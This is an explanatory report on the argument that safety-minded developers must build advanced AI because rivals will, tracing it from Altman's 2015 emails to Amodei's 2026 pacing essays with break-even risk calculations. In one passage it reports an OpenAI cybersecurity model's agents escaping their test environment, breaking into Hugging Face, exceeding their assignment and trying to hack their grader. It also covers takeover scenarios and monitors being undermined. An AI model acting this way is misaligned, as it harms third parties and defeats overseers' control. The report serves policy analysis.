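# The argument that responsible developers must build AI first because it will be built anyway

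## What is the argument that responsible developers must build AI first?

Several of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence also warn that it could kill everyone. People at these companies often give roughly the same reason for building it anyway. Someone will build advanced AI (loosely, systems that match or outdo people at most intellectual work) whatever any one company does, they say, so a careful developer should get there first, or at least stay near the front. This report uses the term "inevitability argument" for this reasoning. Its best-known proponents work at frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

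In 2023 the chief executives of those three companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, a figure the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) cites in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, quit Anthropic and accused the two firms of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, whose job is to make Anthropic's models safe, agreed about the danger and put the chance of extinction at more than one in ten within a decade, according to the Hindustan Times, in *Making AI safer is not impossible*. That same week the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, asked why people who believe this are building AI.

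In Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’*, an academic psychologist gives three reasons why companies build AI despite the risks. The companies think that the benefits outweigh the risks, that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and that a rival will get there anyway, so the "responsible one" should arrive first. Only the last is the inevitability argument. The other two would be reasons to build even without rivals, so refuting the inevitability argument doesn't refute the whole case for building. But only the race with rivals explains the hurry, because a developer without rivals could take its time.

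### What people fear, and what "first" could mean

The catastrophe people discuss most is loss of control. In Häggström's account, it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever skills taking over the world requires, this may happen fairly soon, and the machine may pursue its own goals at our expense unless developers manage to align them with human values. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the difficulty of alignment to chess, where a novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. A separate fear is misuse, in which people use AI to do the damage. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) want a world where no individual or small group could use AI to cause a catastrophe. They also want strong checks on whoever controls the technology, because a company or government with a powerful enough system might seize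 power and keep it.

The strength of the argument depends on which of these risks one fears most. Who builds AI first clearly matters if the main fear is a power grab. If the main fear is loss of control, it matters only to the extent that the developer's care helps keep the AI under control. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about such risks, wrote in TIME in 2023 that one side can get ahead and win a classic arms race, but with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself".

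"First" can mean different things in this argument. It might mean first to market, but *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) notes that first-mover advantages don't always exist, and that companies have less reason to cut corners on safety where those advantages are weak. It might also mean first to a lead so large that nobody can contest it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats as a key open issue whether a winner could turn a technological lead into such a decisive advantage. In *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), the computer scientist David Bau describes Dario Amodei's version as building the most powerful AI first so that a safety-conscious lab can set the norms for everyone else.

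Being first can also mean having lead time, where a company builds before its rivals but does not hurry to release. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, a critical reply to the essayist Scott Alexander, summarises a fallback plan that Alexander wants to keep available. The careful companies race to build the dangerous system as far ahead of less careful rivals as they can, use the lead to make it safe, and release it at the last possible moment before those rivals catch up. This is probably the most coherent meaning of "first" for someone whose real concern is safety, because it specifies what the lead is for.

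### The trolley

The argument resembles the trolley problem, which comes from a paper by the English philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley with failed brakes is heading for five workers on the track. The driver can steer it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. Later versions replace the driver with a bystander who can pull a lever. Most people who hear the case think it is at least permissible to turn the trolley.

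In the AI version, the trolley is the arrival of advanced AI and the lever is the decision to join the race. If nobody pulls the lever, a careless developer builds the technology instead of a careful one. This comparison describes the argument, but the developers don't seem to use it themselves. *AI safety*, a forum post, does cast advanced AI as the trolley, but it concerns a different dilemma and its author has since withdrawn it.

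Foot's case is hard because the one worker would have lived if the driver had done nothing. In the AI version, everyone stands on both tracks, and the careful track just carries a lower chance of hitting them. If that description is right, there is hardly a dilemma left. Anyone who steps back from the lever to avoid responsibility for harm has raised the risk for everyone, and their restraint starts to look like a harmful kind of idealism. Writing down the argument's premises makes it easier to judge whether the description is right.

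### The premises

1. Someone will build advanced AI at about the same time whether or not we take part.
2. How things turn out depends on who builds it.
3. We are safer than the others who would build it.
4. Our joining does not make matters worse.
5. Restraint by us alone changes nothing.

Therefore, we should build.

Premise 1 is the inevitability premise. Häggström finds an extreme form of it in a 2019 remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "technology happens because it is possible". The words "at about the same time" matter because even if a technology is certain to arrive, a ten-year delay would leave a lot of time for safety research. Testing the premise means asking whether advanced AI would get built without the developers who call themselves responsible, and whether China's AI programme would reach the same point if American companies held back.

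Premises 2 and 3 together make up the better-hands premise, the claim that the outcome is much safer if this developer builds advanced AI rather than a rival. Anthropic's 2023 statement provides a good test of premise 2, perhaps unintentionally, by describing a range of possible worlds. In the optimistic ones, existing safety techniques are already largely sufficient, and the statement acknowledges that the stakes of anything Anthropic does are much lower. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system broadly smarter than people, and nobody should build it. For loss of control, it therefore matters who builds the system mainly in the worlds between these, where safety is hard but careful people can manage it. The risks of misuse and power grabs could make the builder's identity matter even if control is easy.

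Premise 3 is a developer's assessment of itself, and its rivals assess themselves the same way. Down To Earth's psychologist pictures the companies as all wanting to hold a genie's lamp and none trusting the others with the wishes. They can't all be the safest, and although any one of them might be right about itself, its confidence is weak evidence when its competitors are just as confident.

Premise 4 is easy to overlook. A developer that joins the race adds a competitor and may speed up the others. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that it had to avoid a scenario in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies. Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore, rather than to an arms race. One person reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would be less careful.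 That person may be right about Bob and still break the ice. Premises 2, 3 and 4 therefore all depend on when a safer developer lowers the overall risk by joining, which is partly a question of arithmetic.

Premise 5, that a company achieves nothing by holding back alone, has a strong commercial intuition behind it. Luisa Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. So even if every company agrees that a slowdown would be safer, none wants to slow down first. This shows that holding back alone hurts the company, but not that it achieves nothing. To establish the premise, we would need to know whether companies really have to race even when racing is dangerous, and what has happened when AI companies did hold back.

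All five premises are about consequences, but the conclusion is about what a developer ought to do, so the argument also needs a moral principle, such as "do whatever leaves the total risk lowest, even if that means building the dangerous thing yourself". Many people would accept the premises but reject the principle. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Zvi Mowshowitz reduces one of Alexander's points to the claim that doing an evil thing is fine if someone else would do it otherwise, and rejects that claim entirely. Whether a developer is excused because someone else would have built the technology is an ethical question, and the charge that restraint is harmful idealism also depends on the answer.

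### Three different conclusions

People use "we should build" to mean at least three different things: that responsible developers should build AI first, stay at the frontier, or not stop unless others do too.

Anthropic's published position is that safety-focused labs should be at the frontier. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company's AI model should behave, calls this strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have such labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. The 2023 statement gives the supporting reasons. The most serious safety problems might only appear in near-human-level systems, some safety methods only work on large models, and if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people with access to them can prove it. A company in third place, a few months behind the leader, could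 still do all of this safety work.

Readers nonetheless easily turn "at the frontier" into "first". Bau and Mowshowitz both do this. Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure* paraphrases the company as thinking it important that "Anthropic builds it first the right way". Others do say "first" themselves. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, Elon Musk has said that as long as someone is going to build human-level AI, he might as well try to be the first. But the argument for building first needs a further premise, that the leader can do something valuable that a close second can't. If that means using the lead to make AI safe, the size of the lead matters a great deal. Oliver Habryka, arguing with Alexander in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

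The instruction not to stop alone is much more modest. Alexander argues against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), the view that careful companies, employees and countries should quit the race even if everyone else carries on. His first choice is a pause that everyone, governments included, agrees on, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment most seriously. You could hold this view without thinking your company is especially safe, because if stopping alone changes nothing, that is true for a mediocre developer too.

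Someone could think that a company already in the race should not quit and also that it should never have entered. This may be why the two sides keep offering analogies that don't address each other's point. Alexander, whose reply Ben Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, says he thinks war is evil but would not demand that Ukraine surrender unilaterally, and that no country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies still have theirs. Those are cases of someone already in a conflict, while Pace answers with cases of someone entering one. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a second group of citizens starts arming to overthrow it first, intending to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, once it has dealt with the cartels, should reward the second militia or arrest it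 too. A reader can accept both sides' analogies, since Alexander's support staying in the race and Pace's oppose joining it.

A company acting alone also has options between stopping for good and carrying on. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier developer announce a halt to its capability research, move those staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if the halt doesn't lead others to pause. This would test premise 5, which implies that such an experiment is pointless.

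### What the trolley picture settles in advance

The trolley picture has one person at one lever, but the AI race has several developers, each with a lever and each treating the others as part of the trolley. To Anthropic, OpenAI's progress looks like something that will happen regardless, and Anthropic's progress looks the same to OpenAI. But as Grace points out, rival companies can respond to each other in ways a trolley can't. They can talk, make commitments and check whether others keep them.

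The trolley picture also has only two tracks, which leaves out agreed pauses, trial pauses like Irving's, and binding rules. Häggström, for example, wants strict regulation in the United States followed by international agreements. A defender of the argument can reply that these options aren't available, and Alexander does think a global pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. But that is a forecast, and the trolley picture includes it as a fixed fact.

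Foot's driver knows that the choice is between five deaths and one, but Häggström notes that no reliable estimates exist of the probability that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. Anthropic warned in its 2023 statement that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Developers could therefore be badly wrong about what happens if a careful developer builds AI first, and have no warning of it.

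Finally, nobody in Foot's story set the trolley moving, and Quartz's *the problem with the trolley problem* stresses that the driver is not responsible for the failed brakes. The AI developers' position is more awkward because some of them helped drive the progress they are responding to. By Anthropic's own account, several members of its future founding team worked out the "scaling laws" in 2019, which showed that AI models improve predictably with more computation and data, and the same team went on to lead the training of GPT-3, an early large language model. Nor does AI progress continue on its own, as a rolling trolley does. Each new generation of models takes new money, chips and research, and a good share of that comes from the companies that describe themselves as standing at the lever.

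## Who has made the argument, and how has it changed?

### Altman and Musk

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and hire many of the fifty or so best people in the field. They would earn start-up-style pay, and the technology would belong to the world through some sort of nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". The exchange was a first step towards OpenAI and became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* has the full text.

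Altman gives the inevitability argument here in a few lines, with its conclusion in the strongest form. He asserts that AI will arrive but omits the most important part of premise 1, that it will arrive at about the same time whatever he does. He assumes the better-hands premise without giving any reason to distrust Google. He also doesn't consider whether a well-funded new rival might make Google hurry.

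In an email a month later, reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, Altman defined the mission as "to create the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment, which seemed to him the safest version of the future. That November, he added a restriction in an email that OpenAI has since published. The new nonprofit's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety, but not before anyone built it.

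During a dispute among OpenAI's founders in September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and his co-founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "avoid an AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly what people can.) Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's lab DeepMind, might create one. Sutskever and Brockman shared that fear, but they also thought the company structure then under discussion would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. In the same email they told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. The fear that one person could use AGI to seize power helps explain why the founders cared so much about who built it first. But less than two years after OpenAI's launch, the founders, who were supposed to be safer people to build AGI, didn't trust each other with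 it.

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and returned to the argument when he launched xAI in July 2023. That spring he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most powerful models. At the launch, NBC San Diego reported, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way". In a 2024 *New Yorker* article cited by Ethics Unwrapped, Andrew Marantz paraphrased him as saying he might as well try to be first, which fits the same reasoning. By November 2023 xAI had become another competitor in the race, and Musk was announcing its first model as in some respects the best in existence, according to Fortune (2023).

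### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes a more careful version of the argument. Its 2023 statement *Core views* based its forecast on the trend in computation going into the largest models. That computation was growing tenfold a year and had plenty of room to grow, because training still cost far less than a big science project like the Hubble Space Telescope. Anthropic wrote that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated. This falls short of the inevitability premise, because extending the trend assumes that everybody carries on, Anthropic included, so it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stayed out.

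Anthropic didn't claim in that statement that it had to be first. It kept most of its research on making models more capable unpublished to avoid speeding up the field, but it also worried that too much caution would leave safety-minded researchers working only on systems far behind the frontier. It said that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, its job would be to sound the alarm, and if nearly unsolvable, its job might be to help halt AI progress while research caught up.

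Andy Matuschak, a software researcher, found the statement "awfully unpersuasive" on AI risk. Matuschak complained that Anthropic had left out incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Matuschak also complained that it had not explained how its actions would affect other labs, or why those labs would take any notice of its safety work. Both complaints are fair, and Dario Amodei answered the second in detail in 2026.

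In Claude's constitution, Anthropic calls its position a bet and makes it conditional on whether "powerful AI is coming regardless". It doesn't argue there that powerful AI is coming regardless. It does say that commercial success is central to its mission, because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. This partly explains why a safety-focused lab sells products, but it also makes Matuschak's point about incentives harder to dismiss, since a company that needs sales to do good will find it easy to believe that whatever sells well is beneficial.

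In January 2026, Amodei stopped treating it as an open question whether powerful AI would be built anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He called its creation "probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps even when people first controlled fire. If one company didn't build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He concluded that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable".

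This is the fullest statement of premises 1 and 5 in any of these documents. But its history supports only the weaker half of premise 1. If AI became inevitable when people tamed fire, then something can be inevitable and still take several hundred thousand years to arrive. The argument needs the stronger claim that others would build AI "nearly as fast." The simplicity of the recipe doesn't establish that, because following it also takes a lot of money and chips.

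Amodei left some room in the January essay for a "slight moderation" of the pace. He argued that if export controls kept advanced chips away from autocracies, the democracies would have a buffer of a few years, which they could use to build more carefully. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he had imagined a two-year lead over China and suggested spending perhaps six months of it on safety. He also wrote in January that much more significant action might eventually be warranted, but only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

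### The call to slow down

By September he thought the evidence had arrived. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He distinguished this "pacing" from a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

Most of the prominent people who rejected the 2023 pause letter called it futile. In comments Fortune collected at the time, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said the research would happen in China if it didn't happen in America, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it a collective action problem. Amodei argues in the September essay that a pause would have been pointless even if it had worked, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone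 to a significant degree, so studying their alignment risks, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

The objection that researchers lacked useful models to study in 2023 no longer applies once such models exist, though the objection that a pause would be futile is as strong in 2026 as it was then. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight". Mowshowitz shares his view of 2023. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the pause letter a mistake and recalls saying so at the time. But Anthropic was already doing alignment research on its own models in 2022 and 2023 and thought that work important, so extra time with those models must have been worth something, even if much less than it would be now.

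Two things changed Amodei's mind. One was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next, more capable generation. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason, and might outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He had written in January that the loop had already started and might be one or two years from a point where models built their successors on their own, so it was presumably the speed that surprised him.

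The other was a security incident that July. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, an OpenAI model trained for cybersecurity escaped from its test environment, and its agents set up a makeshift bulletin board to coordinate. They then broke into Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, through nine vulnerabilities in a piece of third-party software. They carried out about 17,600 operations there, and Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. One agent admitted on the board that it had gone beyond its assignment, but reasoned that it couldn't complete the task otherwise and that the others were doing the same. Amodei emphasised that the agents also tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that a swarm just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network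 of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months. He gave no calculation for that forecast. He also said Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, so he didn't treat the problem as OpenAI's alone.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, from a group such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. CzechCrunch adds that they would get a desk, a pass and a company laptop, and could publish findings without the company editing them.
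2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. A model that learned to escape ordinary containment, for example, would need certification before its developer went further. Competitors who make such a deal might break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government to shelter it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil* (2026) lists military uses of biology and AI's capacity for self-improvement as the things they would limit. Amodei told CBS that the toughest dilemma was what to do if China refused.

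According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the time gained would go to alignment, testing, more reliable day-to-day operations, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own, and that step lets outsiders check but doesn't slow anything down. Steps two and three would slow development through coordinated restraint, and Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would buy time without developers losing their commercial advantage. So in September he still held premise 5, but he no longer treated coordination among rivals as hopeless. Anthropic adopted some delays of its own only later.

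Altman and Musk, who had both started AI projects arguing that nobody could stop the technology, endorsed the essay almost immediately. Musk posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would bring in evaluators too. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman also told employees the company was considering slowing down.

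Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable to build. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a summary of the same article, he notes that Amodei's worries weren't strong enough to delay the share sale. He also objects to comparing embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, who get results because the government can impose serious penalties. This objection seems right about embedded evaluators on their own, though Amodei's next essay dealt mostly with legislation.

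### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei explained at length why Anthropic exists, then argued that a law should include risk assessments, audited tests, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a mechanism for pacing the frontier.

Amodei starts from the premise that the risk from AI depends on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well can therefore lower the risk from its own models. Amodei also believes Anthropic can make everyone's models safer, so that the total risk is lower than if the company didn't exist. He calls this process a "Race to the Top", and says it doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

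When Anthropic publishes a safety technique, other companies can adopt it. When it publishes detailed analyses of the risks, the public can oversee the industry better. Responsible practices also attract recruits. Amodei writes that many of the people Anthropic hires chose it because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. After a few such messages, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert the same pressure. Amodei compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, which people underestimate because nobody directs it.

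This is an answer to Matuschak's question about why other labs would pay attention. Amodei's evidence is his own recollection of recruiting, but there is also a fairly clear public example. OpenAI promised embedded evaluators on the same day that Anthropic did, and it's hard to imagine that happening without Anthropic's announcement. But Mowshowitz, reviewing Part 2, writes that the commitment hasn't been fully carried out. The labs let evaluators in but don't give them an employee's full access, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. So the practice did spread, in a weaker form than Amodei had announced. Mowshowitz also worries that rivals may get a false picture of what recruits want. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may name a safety practice as their reason for applying even if it wasn't.

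Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. The race to the top works better for the company in the lead, because a leader has more power to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage this tension, has made many mistakes, and has at times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

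Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is running two races at once. It races towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to lead a race to the top on safety, and it draws its rivals into both. Whether that is a good trade depends on how good the resulting safety standard is, and Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own practices woefully inadequate. If he is right, the rivals speed up a lot and copy a standard that wouldn't save anyone. His second point, which doesn't depend on that judgement, is that Anthropic could slow down in the first race and keep some of the benefit of the second. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. The strength of this point depends on how much of the benefit Anthropic would keep, which neither of them estimates.

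### Stopping

In Part 2, Amodei repeats that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

Only the first of these depends on rivals. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question of whether a pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. If he says yes, rivals are the only obstacle. If he says no, he has other reasons to oppose a pause, and better coordination wouldn't change his mind.

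Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice in time if it couldn't. The promise to stop is consistent with the rest of the argument, since it makes no difference whether AI is in better hands if nobody can control it. But Anthropic warned in 2023 that signs that AI can't be controlled might be sudden and hard to spot. The promise takes effect only when the company changes its mind, so it depends on the company recognizing that it should.

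### From "first" to "more slowly"

The premise about timing has weakened most. Altman thought in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, and Amodei thought in January 2026 that nobody could even slow it substantially. Eight months later Amodei was proposing that the leading developers work together to gain a year or two. If they can, when advanced AI arrives depends partly on their choices. The inevitability premise is now only that no single company can change the date much and that nobody can stop AI development altogether. The argument now depends mostly on premise 5.

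The better-hands premise is still part of the argument, but its meaning has changed. OpenAI's founders cared about who would control the technology. In Part 2, Amodei cares more about how everyone builds it, and he sees Anthropic's job as improving its rivals as well as outdoing them. The argument therefore depends less on one company winning and more on whether its rivals copy its good practices. Altman ignored premise 4 in his email, whereas Amodei acknowledges it as a drawback but believes Anthropic has done enough good to outweigh it.

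The argument still involves being first, but no longer as a company's goal. Altman and Musk used the word "first" about their own projects. Anthropic wanted to be at the frontier, reached the front anyway by Karpf's account, and then asked everyone to slow down. Amodei now writes about countries being first. He argues that the democracies must "comfortably beat" the autocracies, and that authoritarian states must not get there before them.

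## When does a safer developer lower the overall risk by joining?

When Amodei says that Anthropic has lowered the total risk from AI, he is comparing the actual world with one where the company never joined the race. One participant in an online forum debate about Anthropic illustrated this kind of comparison with rough numbers. Suppose someone at the company puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if Anthropic builds AGI and 30 percent if another company does. That person could find a 15 percent chance of killing everyone appalling and still think Anthropic should build AGI.

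Another participant replied that Anthropic might not be first, and that if it is, the other companies won't stop building. The first participant agreed that the benefit of joining is therefore smaller than the difference between the two figures. The worked examples below show how to calculate how much smaller, using illustrative numbers that are not estimates of the real risks.

### The break-even point

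Picture a careful developer deciding whether to enter the race. If it stays out, a rival builds AGI and the risk is 30 percent. If it joins, say it has a one-in-four chance of getting there first. The risk is then

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 30% = 26.25%

So joining lowers the risk by 3.75 percentage points rather than 15, because a rival wins anyway three times out of four. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, that is still about 300 million fewer expected deaths.

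But joining may also speed up the race, which is the worry behind premise 4. If the speedup adds more than 3.75 points to everyone's risk, joining raises the overall risk, even if the developer is twice as safe as its rivals.

The example also left out what rivals do afterwards. Suppose the careful developer builds AGI safely, others build theirs a year later, and these later systems bring a further 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then 15% + 0.85 × 10% = 23.5%. If the 30 percent already includes everything that follows a rival's win, joining lowers the risk by only about 1.6 points. The participant who proposed the example replied that the first company won't have a monopoly forever, but it might strongly influence what people first use AGI for and what rules they make about it. The better-hands premise therefore depends on the winner's influence lasting.

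### What staying out might achieve

The calculation so far assumes premise 5, that the developer achieves nothing by staying out. If its refusal instead raises the chance of a coordinated halt by *s*, and the risk under a halt is 5 percent, then staying out gives a risk of 30 − 25*s* percent. This is lower than the 26.25 percent risk of joining once *s* exceeds 0.15, even if joining wouldn't speed anyone up. If joining adds two percentage points of risk through haste, staying out is safer once *s* exceeds 0.07.

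In general, joining lowers the overall risk when

*f* × (*q* − *p*) > *a* + *s* × (*q* − *h*)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Risk if the careful developer is first | 15% |
| *q* | Risk if a rival is first | 30% |
| *f* | The careful developer's chance of being first, if it joins | 25% |
| *a* | Risk that joining adds by speeding up the race | Joining loses above 3.75 points |
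| *s* | How much staying out raises the chance of a halt | Joining loses above 15% |
| *h* | Risk under a halt | 5% |

The left side is what the world gains from having a careful competitor, and the right side is what it loses through haste and a smaller chance of stopping.

Whether joining lowers the risk depends less on the overall level of danger from AI than on how much safer the careful developer is in proportion, how likely it is to win, and whether its refusal would influence anyone. If a halt would remove nearly all the risk and joining would not speed anyone up, the break-even value of *s* is *f* × (1 − *p*/*q*). With *f* at 25 percent, that is 12.5 percent whether *p* and *q* are 15 and 30 percent or 40 and 80 percent.

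People disagree sharply about the last of these. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a unilateral slowdown would probably backfire. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince others that they are dangerous. A company that stopped then would seem to be raising a false alarm, and *s* might even be negative. He allows that a unilateral pause to sound the alarm could one day be the best option. Some of Anthropic's critics expect a much larger effect, because a company that gave up billions in revenue for fear of human extinction would frighten its rivals' employees and many politicians.

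In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that the risk of an AI takeover is 7 percent if strong international cooperation allows ten years for safety work, and 75 percent if hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort. Given that gap, even a small increase in the chance of cooperation would be very valuable. Yet he recommends working mainly on the plans that need less political will, including one where a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work. Someone can think an international halt would be far better and still doubt that they can help bring it about.

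### If nobody can align it

The left side of the formula depends on *p* being well below *q*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that for superintelligence the two are practically equal. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* argues that current techniques don't produce AIs that do what their operators intend. Fixing that would normally take a lot of trial and error, and with superintelligence there is no room for error. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators at Chernobyl, who neglected their safety manuals but at least had manuals and a well-understood reactor. They argue that a developer's good intentions don't help if nobody knows how to give an AI the intended preferences.

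If they are right, *f* × (*q* − *p*) is zero and only the downsides of joining remain. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, makes the point in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, by asking what good it does if Anthropic's system kills everyone a bit earlier than OpenAI's would have.

This argument is valid, but it needs a very strong premise, that careful developers have almost no chance of success. A weaker version is more troublesome for Anthropic. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance to the world Yudkowsky and Soares describe, where any superintelligence is fatal, and keeps the 15 and 30 percent figures for the remaining worlds. The total risks become 32 and 44 percent. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, so joining lowers the risk by 3 points instead of 3.75. But a halt is worth more than before, because it prevents catastrophe even where superintelligence is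 always fatal. Staying out is now better if it raises the chance of a halt by just under 8 percent, about half the 15 percent needed before.

### Can care change the odds?

Karnofsky thinks ordinary, incremental improvements reduce the risk, and he rejects the view that disaster is nearly certain unless developers become dramatically safer. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he put the odds of things going well at roughly 50%, even if humanity stays reckless. He hopes that AI will spend some time at about human level, when fairly simple measures could get useful work out of it. Even a few months at that level could yield "millions of person-years" of research on making later systems safe.

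He and Yudkowsky and Soares mainly disagree about whether there will be a period when AI is good enough to do safety research but not yet good enough to be fatal when something goes wrong. A developer that uses such a period well has a lower *p* than one that rushes through it, but if there is no such period, being careful doesn't help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is somewhere in between. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he says that the best plan he knows is either to get lucky or to have AIs solve the problem for us, and that the AIs might be working to undermine the people checking their results. He thinks some version of this might work, but that no developer, Anthropic included, has a plan that a prudent civilization would accept.

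There is better evidence that care matters when the risk is misuse. Karnofsky's example is Anthropic's work on "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get a model past its restrictions. The company's own policy called for strong defences against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons. Meeting that requirement took work from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic wouldn't have done it without the policy. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

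The same defences also show how a careful company can slip. A security blogger's reading of the company's latest risk assessment, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company has also rewritten its threshold for AI that helps create novel weapons. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The company says it changed the wording to fit the threat better. That may be true, but a developer that writes its own thresholds is not a neutral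 judge of its own *p*.

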